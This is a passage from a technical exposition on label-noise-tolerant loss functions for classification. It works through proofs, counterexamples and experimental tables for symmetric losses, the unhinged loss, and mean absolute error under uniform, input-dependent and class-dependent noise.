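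The minimiser of the 0–1 risk is hard to find because the loss gives training no gradient to follow and makes the risk non-convex. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) cites proofs that, for linear classifiers, even getting within a constant factor of the lowest possible risk is computationally hard. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), the strongest of these results apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier. Hardness results for algorithms that may return any classifier rest on further unproven assumptions, some from cryptography.

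These results allow any pattern of labels. When a linear classifier can separate the clean data and the noise is random, specialised algorithms can learn the classifier in polynomial time.

### Squared error with a linear classifier

Manwani and Sastry apply squared error directly to the score, without softmax, so the loss is (f(x) − y)². For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, where x includes a constant 1 so that w covers the intercept. Setting the derivative of the clean risk to zero gives

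w* = (E[xxᵀ])⁻¹ E[xy]

The matrix E[xxᵀ] contains the average products of pairs of input variables. Label noise leaves it unchanged because it does not touch the inputs. In the second factor, noise replaces y with a label whose average is (1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y. The noisy minimiser is therefore

w*_η = (1 − 2η)w*

All the scores shrink by the same factor and keep their signs, so the predictions don't change. With both slope and intercept free, the scores for the three points are −1.16, −0.03 and 0.19 on clean labels, and −0.46, −0.01 and 0.08 with 30% of labels flipped. The threshold is 10.14 in both cases, and all three points are on the correct side.

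Squared error meets Manwani and Sastry's definition here but fails the stricter 2025 version, because the shrunken weights no longer minimise the clean risk.

Manwani and Sastry expected the result to hold for any family of classifiers. It does hold for any family that contains every positive multiple of its members. Writing f as (1 − 2η)g makes the noisy risk of f equal to (1 − 2η)² times the clean risk of g, plus a constant, so the best f is (1 − 2η) times the best g. If the family lacks some of these multiples, tolerance can fail. One example is the family x + b, whose slope is fixed at 1, with the inputs −1.2 and 0.2 in class −1 and the input 1 in class +1. Training on clean labels puts the threshold at 0.33, which classifies all three inputs correctly. Flipping 30% of labels moves the threshold to 0.13, which misclassifies the input 0.2.

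### The iris experiment

In their iris experiment, Manwani and Sastry tested the 0–1 loss and squared error as well as log loss and the hinge loss. For the 0–1 loss, they used a stochastic method that needs no gradients and converges to the minimum for linear classifiers if the steps are small enough. The table gives the average accuracy on the original labels for each loss.

| Labels flipped | 0–1 loss | Squared error | Log loss | Hinge loss |
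|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| 30% | 97.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 83.7% |

At 30% noise, accuracy had fallen by half a point with the 0–1 loss, 2.5 points with squared error, 8.6 with log loss and 14.9 with the hinge loss. This is the order one would expect from the theory. But without noise, squared error was six points less accurate than log loss, and at 30% noise the two were only level. The definition of noise tolerance compares results for the same loss at two noise rates, so a tolerant loss need not be more accurate than an intolerant one.

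The 0–1 result also shows that a trained classifier can fall short of the exact minimiser. Some linear classifier makes no errors on this task, but the search reached only 97.5% accuracy on clean labels.

### A condition on the losses for the two labels

The proof for the 0–1 loss uses only one of its properties: whatever the prediction, the loss is 1 for one label and 0 for the other. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, turned this into a general condition. For every input and every classifier, the losses for the two labels must add up to the same constant K:

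L(f(x), +1) + L(f(x), −1) = K

Later papers call such a loss symmetric, which is a different use of the word from symmetric noise. If a label flips, its loss changes from L to K − L. The noisy risk is therefore

R_η(f) = (1 − η)R(f) + η(K − R(f)) = (1 − 2η)R(f) + ηK

With K = 1, this is the formula for the 0–1 loss. For any η below 1/2, the noisy risk ranks all classifiers in the same order as the clean risk, so the two risks have the same minimisers in every model class, which is more than the definition requires.

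The table shows which of several losses are symmetric. Each loss is written as a function of the margin m, the label times the score. Changing the label reverses the sign of m, so a symmetric loss's values at m and −m must add up to the same constant for every m.

| Loss | Formula | m = 2 | m = −2 | Sum | Sum for m = 5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
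| Ramp | 1 − m, kept between 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 5.01 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Squared error | (1 − m)² | 1 | 9 | 10 | 52 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses meet the condition. Both resemble the 0–1 loss but slope gradually from their highest value to their lowest. The logistic loss fails the condition because its value for the wrong label keeps growing with the score, while its value for the right label cannot fall below zero.

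With two classes, the model's predicted probability for the label, u_y, is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so the sigmoid loss equals 1 − u_y. This is half the mean absolute error, so the noise tolerance of mean absolute error with two classes also follows from this condition.

Squared error is noise-tolerant for linear classifiers without meeting the condition, so the condition is sufficient for tolerance but not necessary. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary for a stronger property, in which the clean and noisy risks rank all classifiers in the same order, including those that choose their scores at random.

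They also found that a non-convex loss is not automatically tolerant. Other researchers had proposed TangentBoost and t-logistic regression, which use non-convex losses, to deal with noisy labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues searched for the minimisers of these losses on Long and Servedio's four points with 30% of labels flipped. Both minimisers got half the points wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the sigmoid and ramp losses with ordinary gradient descent. These losses are not convex, so training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and they ran it three times and kept the best result. One of their artificial datasets has 4,000 points in two classes separated by a vertical line. About half the points in each class lie close to the line, and most of the others form a distant cluster, much farther away in one class than in the other. With 10% of labels flipped, a support vector machine was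 77.8% accurate, while the sigmoid and ramp losses stayed above 96% even with 40% flipped. Squared error also failed to find the line, but it would have failed with clean labels too, because noise only shrinks its weights.

The advantage was smaller on real data. On Ionosphere, a set of 351 radar measurements, flipping 40% of the training labels lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 74.2% for the sigmoid loss and from 85.2% to 70.3% for the support vector machine. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not rule out a drop for a tolerant loss like the sigmoid. Ghosh and colleagues argued that the theorem should hold approximately for large samples and model classes that are not too complex, but they left the proof to future work.

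### The unhinged loss

The sigmoid and ramp losses are both non-convex, because no loss that distinguishes right from wrong predictions can be symmetric, convex and never negative. If L is a symmetric loss, then L(m) = K − L(−m). If L is also convex, the right-hand side is concave, so L is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. A straight line that falls as the margin grows eventually drops below zero.

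Van Rooyen and colleagues gave up the last of these properties. They proposed the straight line 1 − m and called it the unhinged loss, because it is the hinge loss without the bend at m = 1. Its values at m and −m always sum to 2. Apart from rescaling and added constants, it is the only convex loss that meets the condition.

Long and Servedio's 2008 theorem does not cover the unhinged loss, because it applies only to losses that approach zero as the margin grows. In their four-point data, flipped labels on the large-margin example made large weights too costly under the logistic loss. With a weight of 44, the unhinged loss on that example is also large after a flip, at 45, but it is −43 when the label is correct, which happens nine times out of ten. Averaged over the noise, the loss at a clean margin of m is

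0.9(1 − m) + 0.1(1 + m) = 1 − 0.8m

A larger margin therefore always lowers the risk. Lemire Paquin and colleagues, who study a multiclass version of the unhinged loss, contrast it with the sigmoid and ramp losses. Those losses are robust because they reduce the influence of misclassified examples, which are more likely to be mislabelled, while the unhinged loss is robust because it increases the influence of correctly classified examples.

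The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so it has no minimiser unless something limits the weights. For a linear classifier, its risk is 1 − w·E[yx]. Among weight vectors of a given length, the best one points along E[yx], the average input after reversing the sign of those in class −1. Noise multiplies this average by 1 − 2η, which leaves its direction unchanged when η is below 1/2. For the four points with γ = 0.05, the average is (0.2875, 0.0375), and weights in this direction classify all four correctly.

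Van Rooyen and colleagues confirmed this on samples of 800 examples from the same kind of data. With 40% of labels flipped, the unhinged loss had an average error rate of 0% over 125 trials, compared with 22% for the logistic loss and 42% for the hinge loss.

Standard losses can behave almost like the unhinged loss under strong regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. Let R be the length of the longest input. If λ is at least R², the weights of a support vector machine are so small that every margin m lies between −1 and 1. The hinge loss equals 1 − m in that range, so the solution is exactly the unhinged one and tolerates symmetric noise. For the logistic loss, the direction of the weights approaches the unhinged solution as λ grows, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. Strong regularisation can therefore make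 logistic regression nearly noise-tolerant without changing the loss.

### Tolerant but inaccurate

A loss that is zero for every prediction is noise-tolerant, because every classifier minimises it with or without noise, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish good predictions from bad ones. The unhinged loss can, but Long and Servedio showed in 2021 that its minimiser is sometimes no better than guessing, even on clean data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly.

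In their example, every input belongs to class +1, and γ is a positive number below about 0.09:

- the input (1, 0) has probability 1/4;
- the input (γ, √(1 − γ²)) has probability 1/4;
- the input (γ, −2γ) has probability 1/2.

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. With γ = 0.05, the unhinged minimiser points in the direction (0.2875, 0.1997). This gives the third input a negative score, and that input makes up half of the data, so the error rate is 50%. Noise leaves the direction unchanged, so training on noisy labels gives the same error rate and the definition is satisfied. Minimising the logistic loss on the same clean data would reduce the error rate to zero.

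This happens because the unhinged loss is a straight line. Raising an example's margin by 1 lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the example is already classified correctly, although only raising the margin of a misclassified example can correct an error. The second input is about nine times as far from the origin as the third, so it has more influence on the direction of the weights despite being half as common.

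Squared error can fail in the same way. Van Rooyen and colleagues calculated that, on Long and Servedio's original four points with clean labels, squared error misclassifies both penalisers whenever γ is below 1/12. They also gave a three-point example in which squared error makes no mistakes and the unhinged loss makes one, so neither loss is always better.

Their results on real data were also mixed. With 40% of labels flipped, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 2% in telling handwritten zeros from sevens, compared with 31% for the logistic loss. On another dataset, the unhinged loss was more stable but less accurate at every noise rate tested. Its error rate stayed at 19% as the noise rate rose from zero to 30%, while that of the logistic loss rose from 4% to 14%.

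Symmetric losses have another drawback, which accuracy does not measure. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, showed that the class probabilities cannot be recovered from the minimisers of these losses. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, the best score under the unhinged loss is 1 whether the probability of class +1 is 0.51 or 0.99. With such scores, the hospital in the earlier example could not tell which cases to send to a doctor, even if it knew the noise rate.

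Charoenphakdee and colleagues also proved that the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses lead to the most accurate possible classifier if the model can choose each score freely. The errors in Long and Servedio's example therefore come from combining the loss with a linear model. But when the model can choose each score freely, the logistic loss also leads to the most accurate classifier under symmetric noise, so a symmetric loss has no advantage in accuracy.

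## The 2017 theorem: mean absolute error tolerates uniform noise below 1 − 1/K

In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues extended the two-class condition on losses to any number of classes. If the losses for all K labels add up to the same constant for every prediction, symmetric noise at a rate below 1 − 1/K doesn't change the ranking of classifiers by risk. Mean absolute error (MAE) meets this condition, but cross-entropy and squared error don't. The theorem applies only to the risk, so the paper uses further arguments to draw conclusions about a trained classifier's error rate. The proof that a low MAE leads to few errors contains an easily corrected mistake, but the extension to finite samples has a more serious gap.

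### Adding up the loss over all labels

With K classes, a loss is symmetric if there is a constant C such that, for every prediction u,

L(u, 1) + L(u, 2) + … + L(u, K) = C

With two classes, this is the 2014 condition. The table shows the sum for three predictions with K = 3, and then in general.

| Prediction u | Cross-entropy | MAE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 3.30 | 4 | 2 |
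| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 4.27 | 4 | 2.62 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 9.23 | 4 | 3.88 |
| Any u, K classes | −(log u_1 + … + log u_K) | 2K − 2 | K‖u‖² + K − 2 |

For MAE, each label i contributes 2 − 2u_i, and the u_i add up to 1, so the sum is 2K − 2 for every prediction. The 0–1 loss is also symmetric, with a sum of K − 1, because any predicted class is wrong for all labels but one.

The sum for cross-entropy is lowest, at K log K, when all classes get the same probability. It has no upper limit, because it grows toward infinity as any one probability approaches zero. The sum for squared error also varies, but only between K − 1 and 2K − 2, because ‖u‖² is at least 1/K and at most 1.

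Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that any loss splits into a symmetric loss and a term that doesn't depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. The symmetric part is the loss minus its average over all K labels. Squared error is MAE plus ‖u‖² − 1, so its symmetric part is MAE, apart from a constant. For cross-entropy, the symmetric part is −z_y + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K, which is linear in the scores and is the unhinged loss for K classes.

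### The proof

Take any classifier f and an input x with true label y. Let L_i be the loss of f at x if the recorded label is i. Under symmetric noise, the recorded label is y with probability 1 − η, and it is each of the other K − 1 labels with probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss at x is therefore

(1 − η)L_y + (η/(K − 1)) × (the sum of L_i over all wrong labels i)

The factor η/(K − 1) can be taken outside the sum only because every wrong label is equally likely. This step fails when the errors are uneven. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the noisy minimiser may then differ from the clean one, and so bounds the difference.

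The next step uses the symmetry of the loss. All K losses add up to C, so the losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L_y. Substituting this gives

(1 − η)L_y + (η/(K − 1))(C − L_y) = Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L_y

The losses for the wrong labels have disappeared, and only the loss for the true label remains. Now average over all inputs and true labels. Since η is the same for every input, the average of L_y is simply the clean risk, and

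R_η(f) = Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))R(f)

The noisy risk is a straight-line function of the clean risk, with slope 1 − ηK/(K − 1). If f* minimises the clean risk, then for any other classifier f,

R_η(f*) − R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))(R(f*) − R(f))

The last bracket is zero or negative. The slope is positive exactly when η is below 1 − 1/K, and then the left-hand side is also zero or negative. So f* also minimises the noisy risk.

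Ghosh and colleagues end their proof here, but tolerance also needs the converse, that every classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. Otherwise, training on noisy labels might find a minimiser that does badly on clean data. Dividing the same equation by its positive slope proves the converse, so the two risks have the same minimisers. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* assumes that each risk has only one minimiser, but the result holds without this assumption.

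The proof makes no assumption about the data distribution, so the classes may overlap and some may be rarer than others. It also works for any model class, because the equation holds for each classifier separately. Even if no classifier attains the lowest risk, one that is within 0.01 of it on clean labels is within 0.01 times the slope on noisy labels.

For a numerical check, take K = 3, η = 0.3 and the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for an input of class 1. The MAE is 0.6 for the correct label and 1.6 and 1.8 for the others. Averaging these losses over the noisy labels gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 1.8 = 0.93. The formula, with a slope of 0.55 and a constant of 0.6, also gives 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.93.

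Lemire Paquin and colleagues shorten the proof by counting the fraction r of labels that are redrawn instead of the fraction that are wrong. Under a symmetric loss, a label drawn at random from all K classes gives every prediction the same average loss, C/K. The redrawn labels therefore add rC/K to the risk of every classifier. The remaining labels are correct, so the noisy risk is a linear function of the clean risk with slope 1 − r.

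### What noise adds to other losses

For a loss that isn't symmetric, the sum over all labels stays in the formula. Write S(u) for this sum. The noisy risk is then

R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))R(f) + (η/(K − 1))E[S(f(x))]

The second term depends on the predictions but not on the labels. For cross-entropy, S(u) grows as the probabilities become more unequal, so symmetric noise acts as a penalty on confident predictions, and the noisy minimiser spreads its probabilities more evenly. When a limited model can't lower its confidence at one input without changing its predictions at others, the penalty can also change which classes it predicts.

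If S(u) varies only a little, it can do only limited harm. Suppose that its highest and lowest values differ by D. The noisy minimiser can then gain at most ηD/(K − 1) from the second term, so its clean risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most

ηD/(K − 1 − ηK)

when η is below 1 − 1/K. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* proves a bound of this kind and proposes losses designed to keep the variation small. For squared error, D is K − 1. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, the bound is 0.72, on a loss that ranges from 0 to 2. With 80% wrong it is 7.2, which guarantees nothing. For cross-entropy, D is infinite, so there is no bound at any noise rate. This gives some support to the claim by Ghosh and colleagues that squared error is more robust than cross-entropy because its sum is bounded, though only at moderate noise rates.

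### The threshold and the slope

A noise rate above 50% doesn't have to be a problem when there are many classes. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the true class still gets 40% of the labels. The errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, which get only 6.7% each, so the true class remains by far the most common. With two classes, all the errors would fall on the one wrong class, making it more common than the true one.

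The slope is the difference between the true class's share of the labels and the share of each wrong class:

(1 − η) − η/(K − 1) = 1 − ηK/(K − 1)

| Classes | Wrong labels | Threshold | Share of the true class | Share of each wrong class | Slope | 1/slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 60% | 4.4% | 0.556 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 20% | 8.9% | 0.111 | 9 |
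| 100 | 80% | 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.192 | 5.2 |

Label noise of 40% is much more damaging with two classes than with ten. Measured by the slope, 40% noise with two classes is about as bad as 80% noise with a hundred. As K grows, the slope approaches 1 − η, because the share of labels that goes to each wrong class shrinks toward zero.

The theorem requires only that the slope be positive, but all differences in risk shrink by this factor. If one classifier's clean MAE is 0.1 lower than another's, its noisy MAE is 0.056 lower with ten classes and 40% noise, and only 0.011 lower with 80% noise. The better classifier still has the lower noisy MAE, but detecting a smaller difference takes more examples.

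When η equals 1 − 1/K, the slope is zero and every label is equally likely regardless of the true class. Every classifier then has the same noisy risk, which is 1.8 for MAE with ten classes.

Above the threshold the slope is negative, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk has the highest clean risk. With ten classes and 95% of labels wrong, the true class gets 5% of the labels and each wrong class gets 10.6%. A model that can choose its prediction at every input would minimise the noisy MAE by giving the true class zero probability, and it would be wrong every time. The labels still carry information, because the true class is the rarest. For two classes, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corruption can be undone unless the two flip probabilities add up to 1, which for symmetric noise means a rate of exactly 50%. Undoing it requires knowing which side of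 the threshold the noise is on, whereas someone training with MAE below the threshold doesn't need to know η.

### The three points again

Manwani and Sastry's example used the inputs 5, 10 and 11 and the classifier sign(x + b). Flipping 30% of the labels made the classifier that minimised log loss misclassify the input 10. They didn't try MAE on these points, but the calculation is short.

With clean labels, MAE is lowest at b = −10.53, which puts the threshold at 10.53 and classifies all three inputs correctly. The predicted probabilities of +1 are 0.004, 0.370 and 0.614, and the average MAE is 0.506. With 30% of labels flipped, MAE is still lowest at b = −10.53. Since K = 2 and C = 2, the noisy risk there is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.506 = 0.802.

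The minimiser stays in place because flipping a label reverses the example's influence without changing its size. If p is the predicted probability of +1, a small increase in b changes the MAE at a rate of 2p(1 − p) for the label −1 and −2p(1 − p) for the label +1. At b = −10.53, these rates are 0.008 for the input 5, 0.466 for the input 10 and −0.474 for the input 11, and they cancel. With 30% flips, each rate becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its clean value, so the three rates still cancel.

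Under log loss, flipping a label usually changes the size of its contribution as well as the sign. At the input 5, a correct label contributes about 0.004 and a flipped one contributes −0.996. A few flips at this easy input are enough to unbalance the contributions and move the threshold.

If training can also adjust the classifier's slope, MAE has no minimiser on these points. With the threshold between 10 and 11, as the classifier gets steeper, the clean MAE approaches zero and the noisy MAE approaches 0.6, but neither reaches its limit. The theorem's formula still applies to each of these classifiers.

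### All the probability on one class

Having the same minimiser with and without noise is useful only if that minimiser is accurate. Ghosh and colleagues therefore add that MAE is classification calibrated, which means roughly that a classifier with a low enough MAE risk also has a low error rate. The published paper states this without proof, but the preprint includes one.

The preprint's proof starts from the wrong formula. It takes the expected MAE at an input with true class probabilities p to be

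|p_1 − u_1| + … + |p_K − u_K|

and concludes that the only minimiser is u = p. But this is the distance between the prediction and the true probabilities. MAE measures the distance between the prediction and a one-hot label, and the average of these distances over the possible labels is

p_1(2 − 2u_1) + … + p_K(2 − 2u_K) = 2 − 2(p_1u_1 + … + p_Ku_K)

A model minimizes the expected MAE by putting all the probability on the class with the largest p_i, since moving any of it to a class with a smaller p_i increases the expected MAE. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the prediction u = p has an expected MAE of 0.92, while (1, 0, 0) has 0.6. If several classes tie for the largest p_i, the expected MAE is the same however the probability is divided among them.

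Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, give the correct minimum, which is 1 minus the largest p_i when the loss is written as 1 − u_y. The preprint makes the same substitution for squared error, where it is valid because the expected squared error is lowest at u = p.

The conclusion survives the correction, since (1, 0, 0) predicts the likeliest class just as p does. It is also possible to say how low the MAE must be. Suppose that class m is the likeliest at some input but the model predicts class j. This raises the chance of an error there by p_m − p_j. The expected MAE exceeds its lowest possible value by

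2u_1(p_m − p_1) + … + 2u_K(p_m − p_K)

None of these terms is negative, and the term for class j is at least (2/K)(p_m − p_j), because u_j is the largest of K numbers that add up to 1. The excess error is therefore at most K/2 times the excess MAE. With two classes, this matches a bound Charoenphakdee and colleagues had proved for the sigmoid loss, which is half of MAE.

Mao and colleagues prove similar bounds for a whole family of losses. For cross-entropy, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible requires a cross-entropy within 0.00005 of its minimum. The same guarantee requires an MAE within 0.002 of its minimum with ten classes, or within 0.0002 with a hundred. These thresholds don't show which is easier to reach, because the two losses have different scales, but the MAE threshold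 becomes stricter as the number of classes grows.

These figures assume that the model can choose its prediction at every input separately. When it can't, even the best classifier in the model class may have an MAE well above the lowest value possible at each input. Mao and colleagues call the difference the minimisability gap, and their bounds for limited model classes include it. The following example has two inputs and the classifier sign(x + b):

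- the input 0 belongs to class −1 and makes up a quarter of the data;
- the input 0.2 belongs to class +1 and makes up the rest.

Any threshold between 0 and 0.2 makes no mistakes, but its average MAE is above 0.92, because the two inputs are so close together that the model must give both of them probabilities near 1/2. Raising b without limit brings the average MAE down towards 0.5, but the classifier then predicts +1 everywhere and gets a quarter of the data wrong. MAE is tolerant here, but training with it leads to 25% errors whether the labels are clean or have symmetric noise. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, standard training with such a loss is "enough to learn the true classifier even under label noise", but this follows from the theorem only if training on clean labels would also find the true classifier.

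The correction matters more for anyone who wants to use the predicted probabilities. An unrestricted model trained with MAE assigns probability 1 to the most likely class and 0 to the rest. If u = p were the minimiser, the model would instead output the true class probabilities, even when trained on noisy labels.

| True probabilities p | Noise rate | Minimiser of cross-entropy | Minimiser of MAE |
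|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 30% | (0.535, 0.26, 0.205) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.36, 0.34, 0.3) | 0 | (0.36, 0.34, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0) |

In the hospital example, a model trained with MAE would send no cases to the doctor, even when the most likely diagnosis is only slightly more probable than the next.

A softmax output reaches 1 only in the limit of infinitely large scores, so a trained network's highest probability will be somewhat below 1. The gap depends on the model and on when training stopped, so the output still can't be used to estimate p.

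### From the risk to a finite sample

Theorem 1 concerns the risk, which nobody can compute. Kumar says in the thesis *Robust Risk Minimization under Label Noise* that all its theoretical results concern the risk except one, which covers training with a finite sample under symmetric noise. That result is Theorem 4 in the 2017 paper.

According to Theorem 4, if the loss is symmetric and the model class has a finite VC dimension, the error rate of the classifier that minimises the average loss on a noisy sample converges, as the sample grows, to that of the classifier that minimises the clean risk. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with two input variables it is 3, because a straight line can separate three points in a triangle in any combination, but cannot do this for any set of four points.

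The proof has two steps. First, it takes from VC theory that the trained classifier's error rate, measured on noisy labels, exceeds that of the noisy risk's minimiser by at most ε, a number that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows relative to the VC dimension. Then it applies Theorem 1 to the 0–1 loss. Differences in error rate on noisy labels are equal to the differences on clean labels times the slope, so on clean labels the trained classifier's excess error is at most

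ε/(1 − ηK/(K − 1))

If ε is one percentage point, this is 1.8 points with ten classes and 40% noise, 5 points with two classes and 40% noise, and 9 points with ten classes and 80% noise.

In the usual bounds, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so keeping the same guarantee takes about 1/slope² times as many examples. For ten classes, that is 3.2 times as many at 40% noise and 81 times as many at 80%. *Label Noise* (2024) suggests that no method can avoid this factor. It proves that the worst-case excess error of any learning method is at least of the order of 1/(κ√n), where κ compares how far the most likely class leads the others in the noisy labels and in the clean ones. Under symmetric noise, κ equals the slope. The worst case also covers other kinds of noise with the same κ, so the result doesn't rule out a better rate for symmetric noise alone.

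The gap is in the first step of the proof. VC theory guarantees that a classifier's error rate on the sample is close to its error rate on the whole distribution. This is enough if training minimises the error rate on the sample. But in Theorem 4 training minimises a different loss, such as MAE, and the proof doesn't show that the resulting classifier has nearly the lowest error rate, or even nearly the same error rate as the minimiser of the MAE risk.

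In the three-point example with 30% of labels flipped, the best threshold, 10.53, has a noisy MAE of 0.802, and a threshold just below 10 has 0.807. Although these differ by less than 0.005, the first classifier is perfect on clean labels and the second gets a third of them wrong. Their error rates on noisy labels are 30% and 43%. A sample large enough to tell these error rates apart may be far too small to show which threshold has the lower MAE. With more data, minimizing MAE will eventually select the better threshold, but how much more depends on the difference in MAE, which the VC dimension doesn't measure. If two classifiers tied for the lowest MAE risk but had different error rates, the error rate after training might never converge as the sample grew.

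Closing the gap requires two more results. The first must show that the average MAE on the sample is close to the MAE risk for all classifiers in the model class at once. The VC dimension isn't enough, because it depends only on the predicted classes, while MAE also depends on the probabilities. The second must connect a low MAE risk to a low error rate. Mao and colleagues provide both results for clean samples. They measure the model class's flexibility by its Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well its classifiers' losses can match random plus and minus signs.

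Theorem 1 extends their result to noisy samples. With MAE written as 1 − u_y, if the trained classifier's noisy risk is within E of the lowest in the model class, its clean risk is within E/slope of the lowest clean risk in the class. Its excess error is then at most K × E/slope, plus a correction for the minimisability gap. The repaired bound has the same 1/slope factor as Theorem 4, but it also has a factor of K and a correction that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

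The resulting guarantee is weak. In the bound by Mao and colleagues, E has one part for the flexibility of the model class and another for chance in which training examples are drawn. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the chance part alone contributes 0.012. For ten classes, this allows an excess error of 12 percentage points with clean labels, 22 points with 40% noise and 109 points with 80% noise. Since error can't exceed 100%, the last bound rules nothing out. Actual classifiers may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theory doesn't show that they will.

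The bigger problem for large neural networks is their flexibility. A network that memorises every wrong label has an average MAE close to zero on the noisy sample. No other network can have a much lower average, so the minimiser in Theorem 4 would be a network that has memorised the noise.

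## When the wrong labels are not spread evenly

Mean absolute error (MAE) can lose its noise tolerance when some inputs or classes have more wrong labels than others. Ghosh and colleagues proved two more theorems for such cases, but both require a classifier with a clean risk of zero, which seldom exists for real data. Human labelling errors are usually uneven, and in some classes the most common label is a wrong one. Neither theorem covers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, although the damage is limited because MAE can't exceed 2. Developers also train language models on comparisons of answers, a special case in which some one-sided errors cancel out.

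### Noise rates that vary from input to input

Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives each input x its own noise rate η_x but keeps the K − 1 wrong classes equally likely. The proof for a single noise rate worked out the expected loss at one input before averaging over all of them. That step still holds with η_x in place of η, so the noisy risk of a symmetric loss L is

R_η(f) = E[Cη_x/(K − 1)] + E[(1 − Kη_x/(K − 1))L(f(x), y)]

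The first term is the same for every classifier. The second term weights each input's loss, with a smaller weight for inputs that have a higher noise rate. With ten classes, the weight is 1 for an input whose labels are always correct and 1/3 for an input with 60% noise. Training on the noisy labels therefore minimises a weighted version of the clean risk.

Suppose a classifier f* has a clean risk of zero and every η_x is below 1 − 1/K, so all the weights are positive. Since the loss is never negative, the loss of f* must be zero at every input. Its weighted risk is therefore also zero, which is the minimum. Any other classifier with a weighted risk of zero must also have a clean risk of zero, so the loss is noise-tolerant.

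If the lowest clean risk is some ρ above zero, the weights can change the minimiser. Let f_η be the noisy minimiser and w the smallest weight. No weight is below w, f_η has the lowest weighted risk, and no weight is above 1, so

w × R(f_η) ≤ weighted risk of f_η ≤ weighted risk of f* ≤ ρ

Dividing by w gives the bound in Theorem 2, where η_max is the highest noise rate at any input:

R(f_η) ≤ ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1))

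For ρ = 0.05, ten classes and η_max = 0.6, the clean risk is at most 0.15. This bound can be tightened when every input has some noise. If all noise rates are between 50% and 60%, the largest weight is 0.444 instead of 1, and the same argument gives a bound of 0.067.

Manwani and Sastry had already shown that minimising the 0–1 loss under uneven noise can select a worse classifier. Their example has 16 equally likely inputs in two classes with a curved boundary, so no linear classifier is perfect. The best one makes two mistakes. Another makes four, including one of those two. Its other three mistakes are on inputs where 40% of labels are wrong. With two classes, each of these mistakes has a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The best classifier's other mistake is on an input with 12.5% noise, so its weight is 0.75. The classifier with four mistakes therefore has the lower noisy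 risk.

Such trade-offs between inputs arise only if the model class is limited. When the model can choose its prediction for each input separately, lowering the loss at one input doesn't raise it at another. The noise at any single input is symmetric, so the most likely true class is still the most likely label. Both MAE and cross-entropy then lead to the right class, even if the clean risk is well above zero.

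### Noise that depends on the class

Theorem 3 drops the assumption that the wrong classes are equally likely. Instead, it requires the correct label for each class to be more common than any single wrong one. In the invented table of vehicles, 75% of trucks are labeled correctly and 25% are labeled "automobile", so trucks meet the condition. With ten classes, 11% correct labels are enough if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, but more than half of the labels must be correct if all the errors go to one class.

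For an input of class y, write t_i for the probability that its recorded label is i. The expected noisy MAE at this input is

2 − 2(t_1u_1 + … + t_Ku_K)

At each input, the expected MAE over the noisy labels is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the most common label, which under the condition is the true class. A classifier with a clean MAE of zero does this at every input, so it minimises the noisy risk, and any other minimiser must do the same.

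Ghosh and colleagues prove this for every symmetric loss that stays between 0 and C/(K − 1), where C is the sum of the loss over all labels. The upper limit is 2 for MAE and 1 for the 0–1 loss. By symmetry, the loss for the true label is C minus the losses for the wrong labels, so the expected loss at the input is t_yC minus the sum of (t_y − t_i)L_i over the wrong labels. Every difference t_y − t_i is positive, so the expected loss is lowest when each wrong label has its maximum loss. Those K − 1 losses then add up to C, so the loss for the true label is zero.

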